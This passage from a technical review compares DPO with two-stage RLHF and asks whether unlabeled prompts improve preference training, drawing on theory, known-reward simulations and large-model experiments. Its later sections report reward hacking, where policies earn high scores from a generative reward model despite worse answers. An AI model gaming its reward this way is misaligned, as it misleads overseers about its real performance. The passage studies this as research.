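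A developer could also let the score change along with the policy. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, add such a self-labeling term to the DPO loss. At each training step, they compute the score β₁ log( π/π_ref ) from the current policy and treat it as a constant, while the penalty has its own coefficient, β₂. For one prompt, the gradient of this term is

Σ_y ∇π(y|x) · (β₁ − β₂) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − β₂ · Σ_y ∇π(y|x)

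The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Since ∇π equals π · ∇log π, what remains is

(β₁ − β₂) · E over y∼π of [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

When β₁ equals β₂, this is zero for every policy and every prompt, apart from noise in the sampled responses. The expectation is the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), so the self-labeling term pushes the policy further from the reference policy if β₁ is larger than β₂ and pulls it back if β₁ is smaller. Either effect can be useful, but neither adds information about which answer to a new prompt is better, because that requires a score that differs from the policy's own.

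### A policy that has to compromise

Suppose the score comes from a separate reward model, and let π̂⋆ be the best unrestricted policy for it. By the same algebra as before, the second stage maximizes

constant − β · E over x∼ρ of KL( π(·|x) ‖ π̂⋆(·|x) )

If the policy class contains π̂⋆, the policy can bring the divergence to zero at every prompt, and the mix of prompts ρ doesn't affect the best policy. Otherwise, the policy must differ from π̂⋆ at some prompts, and ρ determines how much the divergence at each prompt adds to the average. Unlabeled prompts can then help by making ρ more like the mix of prompts the model will receive in use.

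A small example shows the gain and the risk of using unlabeled prompts. Each prompt is a number s, and there are two responses, 0 and 1. Response 1 is better than response 0 by s when s is positive, and worse by |s| when s is negative. For instance, response 1 could be a long answer, response 0 a short one, and s how much the user gains from the extra length.

People have labeled comparisons only at s = 1. In use, half the prompts have s = 1 and half have s = −3. The reward model computes the score gap between the two responses as w · s, and with enough labels it learns w = 1. The policy must give the same response to every prompt. Because β is negligible, training picks the response with the higher average score.

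DPO trains only on prompts with s = 1, where response 1 wins, so it picks response 1. In deployment, its average reward is ½ · 1 + ½ · (−3) = −1 relative to always giving response 0. RMB-PO also picks response 1, because its second stage uses only prompts with s = 1. RMB-PO+ trains on unlabeled prompts with the same mix as in deployment. On these prompts, the reward model predicts an average of −1 for response 1, so RMB-PO+ picks response 0 and gets 0. RMB-PO and RMB-PO+ use the same reward model and both sample fresh responses, so the whole gain of 1 comes from the prompts.

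Suppose the policy can depend on s, with log odds θ · s for response 1. Training on the labels at s = 1 makes θ positive, so the policy gives response 1 at s = 1 and response 0 at s = −3. It averages ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5 without any extra prompts. Here a more flexible policy helps more than unlabeled prompts, provided it extrapolates correctly.

The reward model had no labels at s = −3, so its prediction there could be wrong. If response 1 is better by 2 on those prompts, DPO's choice averages 1.5. RMB-PO+ still picks response 0 and gets 0, so the extra prompts lower the average by 1.5. The flexible policy makes the same wrong extrapolation and stays at 0.5.

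| True advantage of response 1 at s = −3 | DPO and RMB-PO | RMB-PO+ | DPO with a policy that depends on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| +2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

RMB-PO+ performs better whenever the true advantage at s = −3 is below −1, so the reward model doesn't need to be exactly right. But a developer can't determine from the labels at s = 1 which row of the table applies.

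The prompt pool must also be representative. Suppose the reward model is correct but only 10% of the prompts in use have s = −3. Response 1 would then average 0.6, but RMB-PO+ would still pick response 0 if the pool were split evenly between the two kinds of prompt.

### Unlabeled inputs in supervised learning

Statisticians have long studied a similar question about ordinary prediction, namely whether adding inputs x without outputs to a set of labeled pairs (x, y) helps to predict y. The extra inputs show how common each x is, but prediction requires knowing what y is for a given x. If the model can represent the true relationship between x and y, and the distribution of inputs contains no information about that relationship, the extra inputs don't improve the estimate.

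Unlabeled prompts can help if the distribution of inputs is linked to their labels. In a common case, inputs fall into clusters whose members share a label, so a few labels are enough to classify every input. Turning DPO's own scores into hard win-or-lose labels relies on a related assumption, that the response the model currently scores higher is usually the better one.

Extra inputs can also help if the model is too simple. Suppose the true relationship is y = x² and the model is a straight line. The best line has a slope of 1 for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 for inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2. Neither line matches the curve, so the better choice depends on where future inputs lie.

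But knowing where the new inputs lie doesn't supply their outputs. If a statistician fits a line to the labeled points, uses it to fill in outputs for new inputs, and then fits another line to everything, they get the same line, because the new points lie exactly on it. DPO's self-labeling fails in the same way. But the statistician could fit a parabola to the labeled points, use it to fill in the new outputs, and then fit a line to those. This gives a better line for the new range if the parabola extrapolates well. In the worked example, the reward model corresponds to the parabola and the one-response policy to the line.

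### How limited are real policies?

A language model can respond differently to different prompts, so its compromises are less crude than giving one response everywhere, but it still can't represent every possible policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that a model has far fewer weights than there are prompt–response pairs, so the true reward will typically lie outside the set of implicit rewards the model can express. This doesn't show how large the error is, and a big network might approximate the true reward closely enough on the prompts that matter.

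When the true reward lies outside this set, DPO's solution depends on which comparisons people collected. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO fits the most frequent comparisons best, even with unlimited labels and exact optimization. In their example, responses A, B and C to a single prompt have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can't make A more likely without making B less likely. The reference policy has θ = 0 and an average reward of 1.

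If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises θ to match A's advantage over C, which makes B, the best response, less likely. With β = 1, θ ends near 1 and the average reward drops to 0.85. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model instead moves θ to about −1, which raises the average to 1.42. So a limited policy class can favor two-stage RLHF even without unlabeled prompts. The example has only one prompt, so the advantage comes entirely from how the two methods weight the responses.

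Shi and colleagues work out which method wins for each combination of limited and unlimited classes, assuming infinite comparisons and exact optimization.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class doesn't contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy class doesn't contain it | RLHF at least as good | Either can win; equal if the classes match |

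In the lower-left case, collecting new labels on the policy's own responses doesn't always let DPO match two-stage RLHF. In the upper-right case, passing the labels through a weak reward model loses information that DPO would keep. The analysis draws prompts for both RLHF stages from the same distribution, so the table doesn't measure what new kinds of prompts would add.

They also tested these cases with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on safety prompts. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. With a perfect reward model, RLHF then beat a version of DPO that received fresh labels during training. When they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, DPO beat RLHF. The results match the theory, but the researchers created these limits deliberately, so the experiments don't show how often such limits arise in large models.

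### Different features and unfinished training

An explicit reward model and a policy's implicit reward score responses differently, even when both start from the same network. The explicit reward model scores the network's summary of the whole response, while the implicit reward adds up log probability ratios for the individual tokens (word pieces). *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how each kind of score changes during training. Raising a response's explicit score also tends to raise the scores of responses with similar summaries. The effect of raising an implicit score depends more on the exact tokens, so the score of a paraphrase can stay the same or even fall.

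This difference could make unlabeled prompts useful even if both scores fit the labels equally well. If the explicit reward model has learned that users want current information, while DPO has mainly learned to favor the word "Ramaphosa", then using the explicit score to train the policy on the Kenyan question would teach the policy something new.

Explicit reward models aren't always more accurate, though. Razin and colleagues found that they were more accurate on paraphrased and translated responses, but that implicit rewards did as well or better on math and code after training on general chat data. Unlabeled prompts often introduce new subjects, where the explicit model may be no more accurate than the implicit one.

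Unlabeled prompts might also help because real training runs take a limited number of steps and may not reach the best policy. The equivalence theorem compares exact optima, and with unlimited computing power a developer could calculate the best policy for a reward model without sampling any responses. Swamy and colleagues consider whether redundant data makes a good policy easier to find, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the original digits already determine the solution. Extra prompts could help in this way without adding any information about preferences.

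Their evidence for this is weak, since nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved their summarization policy. Self-labeling with DPO's unchanged implicit reward can't complete a policy's training, because even a half-trained policy is already optimal for its own scores. A separate reward model could still improve such a policy.

### Is judging easier than answering?

Many problems have answers that are easier to check than to find, which computer scientists call a generation-verification gap. Swamy and colleagues propose that this gap explains why two-stage RLHF often beats DPO with the same labels. They hypothesize that people's preferences follow a fairly simple reward function, which a neural network can learn from fewer examples than a complex one. The first stage finds a simple reward, so the second stage only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while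 DPO has to search all policies.

They illustrate the idea with a maze. A reward model can learn from a few examples that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to know which way to turn in every cell. If the prompts are starting cells, labels from a few of them might be enough to train an accurate reward model but not a policy that can find the exit from the other cells. Training the policy on unlabeled starting cells would then help a great deal.

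The theorem behind the hypothesis shows that RLHF with a restricted class of simple rewards gives the same policy as maximum likelihood over the policies that are optimal for those rewards. It assumes that the second stage reaches the unrestricted optimum exactly and that the implicit reward of the best restricted policy is one of the simple rewards. The theorem doesn't show that human preferences are simple or that reward-model training finds simple functions.

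According to Shi and colleagues, the policy's task could be harder because a language model chooses one token at a time, so it needs a value for each partial response. That value depends on both how the reference policy would probably continue and the reward of the finished response. Even if the reward depends on only a few features, these values can depend on many.

In one constructed two-token task, the reward for the first token depends on k of d features. The reward model's squared error can shrink like k · log(d)/n, up to constants, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With 4,096 features, 5% of them relevant, k · log(d)/n is about 2.4 times smaller than d/n.

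This result has two limits. The faster rate requires fitting the reward model with a method that restricts how many features it uses, and Shi and colleagues prove only a slower rate, √( k · log(d)/n ), for a version that is practical to compute. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method. The lower bound on DPO's error requires at least about d² comparisons, which is nearly 17 million for 4,096 features.

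Swamy and colleagues raise an objection to their own hypothesis. If the reward and policy classes match, both contain the same number of candidates, so standard learning theory predicts that both need the same number of labels. They respond that neural networks tend to find simple functions even in very large classes. Nobody has fully explained this tendency, though there are several competing explanations. Still, the hypothesis correctly predicted that the advantage of two-stage training would nearly disappear on two summarization tasks designed to remove the gap. It also predicts that the advantage vanishes with unlimited labels.

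Razin and colleagues challenge the related claim that implicit rewards are less accurate because the policy must learn to generate good answers as well as recognize them. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ, while the policy's probability of giving a correct answer rises by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). If the reference policy gives a correct answer once in a trillion tries and δ/β is 2, the trained policy could recognize every correct answer and still produce one only about seven times in a trillion.

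One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. They are easy to check but can be very hard to find. Both kinds of reward model were trained from Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model. The implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model, yet the policy that defines the implicit reward generated no valid routes.

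This is strong evidence that learning to judge doesn't require learning to generate, but it doesn't refute the whole hypothesis, which Swamy and colleagues use to explain the quality of the final policy. In this experiment, DPO produced a model that was excellent at judging but useless at generating. A second stage might not have fixed that, because if the policy never samples a valid route, there is no valid route for the reward model to score highly. More graphs of the same difficulty wouldn't change this.

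A generation-verification gap would help explain why two-stage RLHF beats DPO, but it doesn't by itself make unlabeled prompts useful. Swamy and colleagues expect two-stage RLHF to have the same advantage with or without extra prompts, which fits their summarization result. In the maze, new starting cells help because a policy that has learned good routes from some cells may still fail from others. If a language model can apply what it learned on the labeled prompts to other prompts, the second stage can provide most of its benefit without unlabeled ones.

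## Simulations with a known reward

The true reward of a chatbot's answer is unknown, so experiments on language models have to grade answers with a judge that may be wrong. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses a reward function, uses it to generate preference labels, hides it from the training methods, and then uses it to grade the trained policies. The experimenter can therefore measure the optimality gap, J(π⋆) − J(π̂), directly, whereas the error bounds only give an upper limit on it.

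The usual setting is a contextual bandit, in which a learner sees a context, chooses one of several actions and receives a reward for it, and the choice does not affect the next context. Answering a single question has the same structure, with the prompt as the context and the whole response as the action. Li and colleagues built two such tasks to compare DPO, RMB-PO and RMB-PO+.

### Twenty comparisons on a line

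In the first task, a prompt x is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the possible responses are y = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The reward has two features:

φ_r(x, y) = ( (y+1) · cos(180°x), sin(180°x) / (y+1) )

The true weights are θ⋆ = (1, 2), so the true reward is

r(x, y) = (y+1) · cos(180°x) + 2 · sin(180°x) / (y+1)

Response 3 is best when x is below about 0.35, and response 0 is best above that. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.86, compared with 1.27 for always giving response 0 and 0.66 for choosing at random.

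Each run used n = 20 comparisons between randomly chosen responses, m = 200 unlabeled prompts, β = 0.01, and a reference policy that gives every response the same probability. Li and colleagues averaged the results over ten random seeds and graded each policy on 5,000 sampled prompts.

The reward model had the right features and only needed to learn the two weights. It agreed with 60–80% of its training labels. Because Bradley–Terry labels are noisy, even the true reward function would agree with only about 74% of them.

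When the policy used the same features as the reward model, the gap was 0.0865 for DPO, 0.0688 for RMB-PO and 0.0652 for RMB-PO+. Li and colleagues conclude that out-of-preference data helps even when the policy has good features.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all three methods have the same exact solution here. If the learned reward has weights θ̂, the best policy has weights θ̂/β, and these also minimize the DPO loss. The minimum is unique because the best fit still gets some labels wrong. One typical prompt is enough for the second stage to find these weights, because the features of its four responses vary in both directions.

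The measured differences therefore probably come from unfinished training. With β = 0.01, the best policy for the true reward has weights of 100 and 200. The optimizer, AdaGrad, takes smaller steps as training goes on, so at the step size of 0.1 used here, a weight would need about a million steps to reach 200 even if the gradient never shrank. Extra prompts may speed up training, but the difference between RMB-PO and RMB-PO+ is only 0.0036, which is weak evidence with ten runs.

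In the second version of the task, the policy's features have the sine and cosine swapped:

φ_π(x, y) = ( (y+1) · sin(180°x), cos(180°x) / (y+1) )

The gaps were much larger, at 0.4871 for DPO, 0.2828 for RMB-PO and 0.2685 for RMB-PO+. This setting is misspecified, and the ordering agrees with the theory of Shi and colleagues, in which RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy class is too limited.

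With the swapped features, a policy can switch directly from response 3 to response 0 only at some x above 0.5. To switch at a lower x, it has to pass through responses 2 and 1. At x = 0.35, responses 0 and 3 are both worth between 2.2 and 2.3, but response 1 is worth only 1.8. The policy therefore has to make mistakes at some values of x, and the training data determine which ones.

DPO's loss covers only the 20 recorded pairs. Between the labeled prompts, the policy can choose responses that the reward model would score poorly, and Li and colleagues attribute DPO's poor result to this conflict. DPO's gap of 0.49 is only a little better than the 0.59 for always giving response 0. RMB-PO scores all four responses at each labeled prompt, which reduces the gap by 0.20. Adding new prompts reduces it by only another 0.014, perhaps because 20 prompts already cover the line fairly well and a policy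 with two weights can vary little between them. Li and colleagues also varied the size of the unlabeled pool and reached the same conclusions.

The swapped features explain only part of the remaining gap of 0.27, because a policy that uses them and always picks its top-scoring response can come within about 0.08 of the optimum. Reward error adds to the gap, but the whole gap was only 0.07 in the version with shared features. Some of the rest may again come from the optimizer, which could have stopped early or settled on a poor solution.

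### Fifty dimensions

The second task is closer to training a neural network on text. A prompt is a list of 50 numbers between −1 and 1, and there are ten responses. The true reward is a fixed neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The reward model and the policy are networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and both learn their features from scratch. There are n = 50 comparisons.

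This table compares the two tasks, with m = 10n for RMB-PO+. The last two columns show how much of the gap disappears from DPO to RMB-PO and from RMB-PO to RMB-PO+.

| Task | DPO | RMB-PO | RMB-PO+ | Removed by new responses | Removed by new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Linear, swapped features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 | 0.204 | 0.014 |
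| Neural | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 | 0.112 | 0.138 |

Unlabeled prompts cut RMB-PO's gap by 43% in the neural task, compared with 5% in both linear versions. This fits the PAC-Bayes argument that prompts matter more when the policy has more freedom. The policy network has thousands of weights, so it can learn a good response to each of 50 prompts and still respond poorly to others.

Using twice as many unlabeled prompts as labels gave 92% of the improvement that ten times as many gave. The gap was 0.1967 with 100 unlabeled prompts, 0.1923 with 250 and 0.1855 with 500.

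The gap falls surprisingly steeply, from 0.323 at 50 prompts to 0.197 at 100. If the part that depends on prompts shrank like 1/m, which is faster than most of the bounds predict, a curve fitted to the results at 100 and 500 prompts would give a gap of only about 0.21 at 50. Small samples need not follow such a curve, but there is another possible explanation.

RMB-PO and RMB-PO+ differ in which prompts they use as well as how many. RMB-PO trains the policy on the same 50 prompts used to train the reward model. A network of this size can memorize 50 noisy labels, so where a simulated label favored the worse response by chance, the reward model may also score that response higher, and the policy learns the mistake. New prompts avoid this particular error. Nika and colleagues' proof has a related requirement, that the two stages use independent data.

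Running RMB-PO+ with 50 new prompts would separate the two explanations, but the reported pools start at 100. If the gap were near 0.20 with 50, most of the benefit would come from using prompts the reward model hadn't seen, and the size of the pool would hardly matter.

### What sets the plateau

Proposition 1 implies that extra prompts can't remove the error that comes from the reward model. A plateau near 0.19 is consistent with this, since a reward model can't learn much about a function of 50 numbers from 50 noisy comparisons. But the plateau could also occur if the policy network failed to learn what it could from the reward model.

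This is easy to check with only ten responses, because a program can score them all with the reward model and pick the highest, without a policy network. β is so small that the gap of this rule is almost exactly what a perfectly trained policy would have. If it were about 0.18, reward error would explain the plateau. Increasing n would also test this, because more labels should lower the plateau if the reward model causes it. Li and colleagues kept n at 50 while they varied m.

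### Differences from language-model training

Having few possible responses also makes training easier. Li and colleagues could calculate the policy's average score over all the responses to a prompt, so every good response contributed to every training step. A language model learns only from the responses it samples, and it may never sample the best one.

The labeled data also cover the responses unusually well, because Li and colleagues chose the responses to compare uniformly at random. Even if the trained policy always gives the same response to a prompt, the policy part of the coverage coefficient is at most √10 (about 3.2), while for a language model it can reach 100 or more. The policy therefore has few chances in these simulations to find strange responses that the reward model overrates, which favors both RMB-PO and RMB-PO+.

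The simulations draw labeled and unlabeled prompts from the same distribution, so they don't test the reward model on subjects missing from the preference dataset, where its scores may be less reliable.

Finally, the simulations use no pretrained model. The policy network learns how prompts relate to one another only from this training, whereas a language model can already apply much of what it learns on one prompt to others. This probably makes unlabeled prompts look more useful than they would be for a language model. The tiny preference datasets have the same effect, because a developer with 50,000 labeled prompts has much less need for 50,000 unlabeled ones.

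### Larger pools in later simulations

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, kept the labels fixed and varied m from 128 to about a million. Their method is a variant of DPO that uses unlabeled prompts with candidate responses. It fits a first policy to part of the preference dataset and uses the remaining labels to estimate when that policy's predictions are reliable. For each unlabeled pair, it either predicts a winner or treats the pair as undecided. It then trains the final policy toward deliberately cautious targets, which at the settings used here are a 67% preference for a predicted winner and 50% for an undecided pair.

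The simulation had 48 equally likely prompts with two responses each. It used 512 labels for the first policy and 1,024 to check its reliability. For each pool size m, Liu and colleagues drew 5,000 separate pools and averaged the results. The gap, which here includes the KL penalty, fell from 5.66 × 10⁻⁴ with a pool of 128 prompts to 2.73 × 10⁻⁵ with 2²⁰ (about a million). An unlimited pool would give 2.66 × 10⁻⁵.

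This floor comes from the method's caution, since a policy that aims for 67% will understate a stronger preference however many prompts it trains on. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound in which the effect of the finite pool shrinks like d/m, where d measures the complexity of the policy class. They also construct difficult cases where the gap is at least of order d/m plus a bias that doesn't depend on m. In the simulation, the part of the gap above the floor shrank more slowly than 1/m over the full range, falling several hundredfold while the pool grew about 8,000-fold.

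A second simulation, with rankings of four responses instead of pairs, shows why the pool matters. It arranges the prompts in twos, so that any weight that raises the first response's score on one prompt lowers it equally on the other. The cautious targets are lower scores on both prompts, so the policy can't match them both. It has to favor one prompt, and which one depends on how often each appears in the pool. The true split is 51% to 49%, but a small pool can be much more lopsided by chance. As the pool grew, the gap again fell and then leveled off.

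The height of that plateau depends on what the method learned from the labels. When Liu and colleagues discarded this information and trained against the worst case over all possible rankings, the gap with 5,000 prompts rose from 4.45 × 10⁻⁵ to 94.21 × 10⁻⁵, and the curve leveled off at a higher value.

These experiments are better evidence about the shape of the curve than about the size of the gain. In the task with 48 prompts, the final policy has only one adjustable number, and one value of that number gives exactly the optimal policy. Even with 128 prompts, the gap was hundreds of times smaller than in Li and colleagues' neural task, though the two tasks use different reward scales.

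*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) also uses a toy task with a known reward, 200 labeled prompts and 1,000 unlabeled ones. It compares ways of training on uncertain scores but keeps this split fixed, so the results don't show how much the unlabeled prompts contributed.

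## Language-model experiments that change the training prompts

Experiments with language models rarely change only the prompts, although a simulation can. Researchers who give the second stage more prompts usually also change the subjects of the prompts, the length of training or the algorithm.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

In the DPO paper's transfer test, only PPO used additional unlabeled Reddit posts, but DPO did better on news articles, with a win rate of 36% to PPO's 26%. Rafailov and colleagues found a smaller difference on unseen Reddit posts, about 61% to 57%. Both policies started from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. These win rates are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the most likely next token. At a temperature of 0.25, which adds a little randomness, the win rates on news were 31% for DPO and 23% for PPO.

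DPO's lead over PPO grew from 4 points on Reddit to 10 on news. We would expect the opposite if the extra prompts had helped PPO generalize. But the extra prompts were also Reddit posts, so they couldn't make the training mix more like news. Unlabeled news articles would have made a fairer test.

PPO's weak results may also have had little to do with prompts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) compared the two algorithms on five preference datasets and gave PPO only the prompts in each dataset. PPO scored higher on all five, by an average of 0.7 points on a 100-point scale that combines 11 benchmarks. This setup compares DPO with RMB-PO, so PPO's lead doesn't depend on unlabeled prompts.

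### Changing the subject but not the number

Ivison and colleagues then kept PPO and varied the prompts. Their starting policy was Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained four reward models, using two sizes (13 and 70 billion parameters) on each of two datasets. The smaller dataset, UltraFeedback, has 60,908 comparisons based on GPT-4's ratings instead of human ones. The larger dataset added five other sources to UltraFeedback, including a little math, for a total of 259,851 comparisons.

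One experiment targeted GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. It used three sets of policy prompts:

- random prompts from UltraFeedback
- math questions mined from UltraFeedback and two public collections of chatbot conversations
- questions from GSM8K's own training set

The researchers found the math questions by having a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model tag prompts by topic, and they discarded the responses that came with the prompts. They report that each set had 20,000 prompts, but GSM8K has only about 7,500 training questions, so the GSM8K set must have been smaller or included repeats. Apart from that, the sets differed only in subject.

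The starting policy solved 46% of the test problems. The best run, which used a 70B reward model and the GSM8K training questions, reached 62%. Most of that gain didn't require math prompts. The 70B UltraFeedback reward model brought the policy to 58% with the full set of 60,908 UltraFeedback prompts, which cover many subjects. The remaining 4 points are about twice the standard error for a difference between two accuracies on 1,319 test questions. But there were about three times as many UltraFeedback prompts as math questions, so the math questions may have helped more at equal numbers.

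Weaker reward models did worse on unfamiliar prompts. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, training on either set of math prompts gave lower math accuracy than training on UltraFeedback's own prompts. The 13B model trained on the mixed data and the 70B UltraFeedback model also struggled to use the mined math questions. Ivison and colleagues suggest that these reward models generalized poorly to prompts unlike those in their training data. The second premise of the argument for unlabeled prompts is that the reward model scores the new responses accurately enough. If their explanation is right, that premise failed for three of the four reward models on at least one set of math prompts.

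A second experiment aimed to improve the policy's overall performance. The researchers added 20,000 math prompts and 20,000 coding prompts to UltraFeedback, then randomly removed prompts to return the pool to its original size of 60,908. This removed about 24,000, or two-fifths, of the original prompts. The table shows the overall average before and after, with the changes in GSM8K accuracy and in the average of two coding benchmarks.

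| Reward model | UltraFeedback prompts | Remixed prompts | Change in math | Change in coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 61.9 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| 13B, mixed data | 61.6 | 60.9 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 62.8 | 62.4 | −1.5 | +1.1 |
| 70B, mixed data | 61.8 | 61.1 | +0.5 | −1.2 |

The overall average fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points for all four reward models. Math accuracy didn't change on average, despite thousands of additional math prompts. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already diverse enough to train these skills, so that shifting the mix mainly took prompts away from other tasks.

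The pool size stayed at 60,908, so this experiment tests the mix of prompts, not the amount. Training on the whole combined pool would have tested a larger m, but a single pass would have taken about two-thirds more training steps. The result shows that unlabeled prompts can replace labeled ones with little loss in performance. PPO had raised the overall average by about 5 points or more from 56.8, and most of that gain remained when two-fifths of the prompts changed.

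The subject of the prompts can still matter, because a policy may end up weaker on subjects that the prompt pool leaves out. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models only on math problems. They replaced the reward model with a program that checked final answers. The models improved on math tests they hadn't trained on but barely improved on coding and science questions, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles.

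### Larger pools

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained GLM4-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on more than 200,000 prompts covering math, code and general chat. The learned reward rose steadily throughout training, but scores on MATH (competition problems) and LiveCodeBench (coding) rose quickly and then leveled off.

Hou and colleagues conclude that adding prompts brings no significant improvement. Their design can't fully support this, because each new batch of prompts also added training steps. The policy may have stopped improving because it could learn little from later prompts, or because it had begun to exploit errors in the reward model. I find the second explanation more likely, because the reward kept rising after test scores stalled, and they also suspect reward-model inaccuracies.

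A better reward model did help. Before PPO, the model averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks. With a 9B reward model and four responses per prompt, PPO raised this to 52.3, and sampling 16 responses per prompt raised it to 53.0. Switching to a 32B reward model gave 53.5 with only four responses. (These runs let the total number of responses grow, so they don't test Tang and colleagues' advice on dividing a fixed budget between prompts and responses.)

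In the same study, new prompts were much more useful when they came with labels. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on solutions to math questions, each marked correct or incorrect. As they increased the number of questions from one-eighth of an 11,000-question set to the whole set, with 40 solutions per question, the reward model's ability to pick the best of several solutions improved almost linearly. For a given total number of solutions, more questions also worked better than more solutions per question. They recommend collecting as many diverse prompts as possible for the reward model but only a moderate number of good ones for the policy.

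In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) tried a much larger increase. They added five million prompts, mostly from open sources, to an original one million, which also changed the mix of subjects. Their smaller model, with about 25 billion parameters, scored 37.7 on their test suite with both the original prompts and the expanded pool.

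The run on the expanded pool peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined. Using all six million prompts by then would have required about 1,700 per step. With smaller batches, the policy would have peaked before it had trained on the whole pool, so the additional prompts could have helped only by changing the mix of training prompts.

How long test scores kept rising during training depended on the source of the reward. For some tasks, such as coding, a program checked the response, and scores rose throughout training. For others, a generative reward model, which is a language model trained to compare responses, compared the response with a reference answer. Scores on these tasks rose until about step 2,800 when the reference was a known correct answer, but only until about step 2,100 when it was the best-scoring of several responses from the starting model. This suggests that reward quality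 determined when scores stopped rising, though the tasks also differ in subject and difficulty.

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, got a much more encouraging result from a larger pool of prompts. They trained Google's Gemma-2-9B with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, and kept the reward model, ArmoRM-8B, fixed. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, was 52.6% with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and about 10 percentage points higher with 60,000 prompts.

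All the prompts here came from UltraFeedback, so the subject matter stayed roughly the same, but the run with more prompts also trained for longer. The starting pool was far smaller than ByteDance's, and Li and colleagues' neural simulation suggests that the earliest additions to a pool are the most useful. ArmoRM's training data also include UltraFeedback ratings, so the reward model had already seen the prompts that were new to the policy. It may have scored responses to them more accurately than it would for unlabeled prompts.

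### Choosing which prompts to add

After the expanded pool failed to help, Shen and colleagues examined the generative reward model's scores for the policy's responses to the new prompts. The scores range from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that a response is as good as the reference. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which would mean that they were better than references chosen for their quality. The researchers read the responses and found that many were worse than the references and had scored high through reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward). Reward hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

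They therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, after adjusting for differences between subjects, and added these to the original million. Until step 2,000, the smaller model did about as well with the combined set as with the original prompts alone. It then kept improving until step 4,000, while the version trained only on the original prompts leveled off. The selected prompts also raised the score of a larger model, with about 150 billion parameters, from 34.0 to 35.1 on a harder test suite. Starting with math and coding raised it a little more, to 35.4. In a human evaluation, the two changes together raised the larger model's overall score from 64.4 to 67.6.

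Adding the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than adding 10%. Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce. But taking a larger share raised both the number of added prompts and their average score. Adding random samples of the same sizes would have shown whether the number alone did any harm.

Ye and colleagues sample several responses to each prompt and favor prompts with a large gap between the best and worst scores, because the policy has more to gain from learning to produce the better response. A language model then writes variations on the selected prompts. After one round of DPO on responses ranked by the reward model, a second round on these rewritten prompts raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 51.6% to 60.1%. Favoring prompts with small gaps instead gave 52.3%.

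In this setting, favoring prompts with low average scores gave 56.7%, slightly less than the 58.5% from favoring prompts with high ones. This doesn't contradict Shen and colleagues' finding, because the two studies use different reward models and measure scores differently. But it suggests that their rule works by filtering out prompts on which their reward model was easy to exploit, and that it may not work with other reward models.

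A badly chosen set of prompts can lower the win rate about as much as a good set raises it. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the choice of which prompts to rewrite changed the win rate by nearly 8 points, close to the effect of having six times as many human prompts.

### Repeating prompts instead of adding new ones

A developer who runs out of prompts can train on the same ones again, so extra prompts are useful only if they give better results than repeating the old ones.

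Ye and colleagues' second round of training allows a rough comparison of new and repeated prompts. The DPO policy they started from had a win rate of 51.6%. Training it on new human prompts raised the win rate to 59.8%, while training it again on selected first-round prompts raised it to 55.3% or 56.1%, depending on the selection method. New prompts therefore did about 4 points better, and repeated prompts produced roughly half as much gain.

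Even that advantage is uncertain. A win rate measured on 500 queries has a standard error of about 2 points. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the policy trained on new prompts scored 8.64 out of 10, slightly below the 8.68 and 8.69 of the policies trained on old prompts. The old-prompt runs also used only a subset of the original prompts, so both the number of prompts and their novelty may have differed. With three other training methods in place of DPO, a second round on new prompts raised the Arena-Hard win rate by only 2.0 to 2.4 points, and these methods had no old-prompt runs for comparison.

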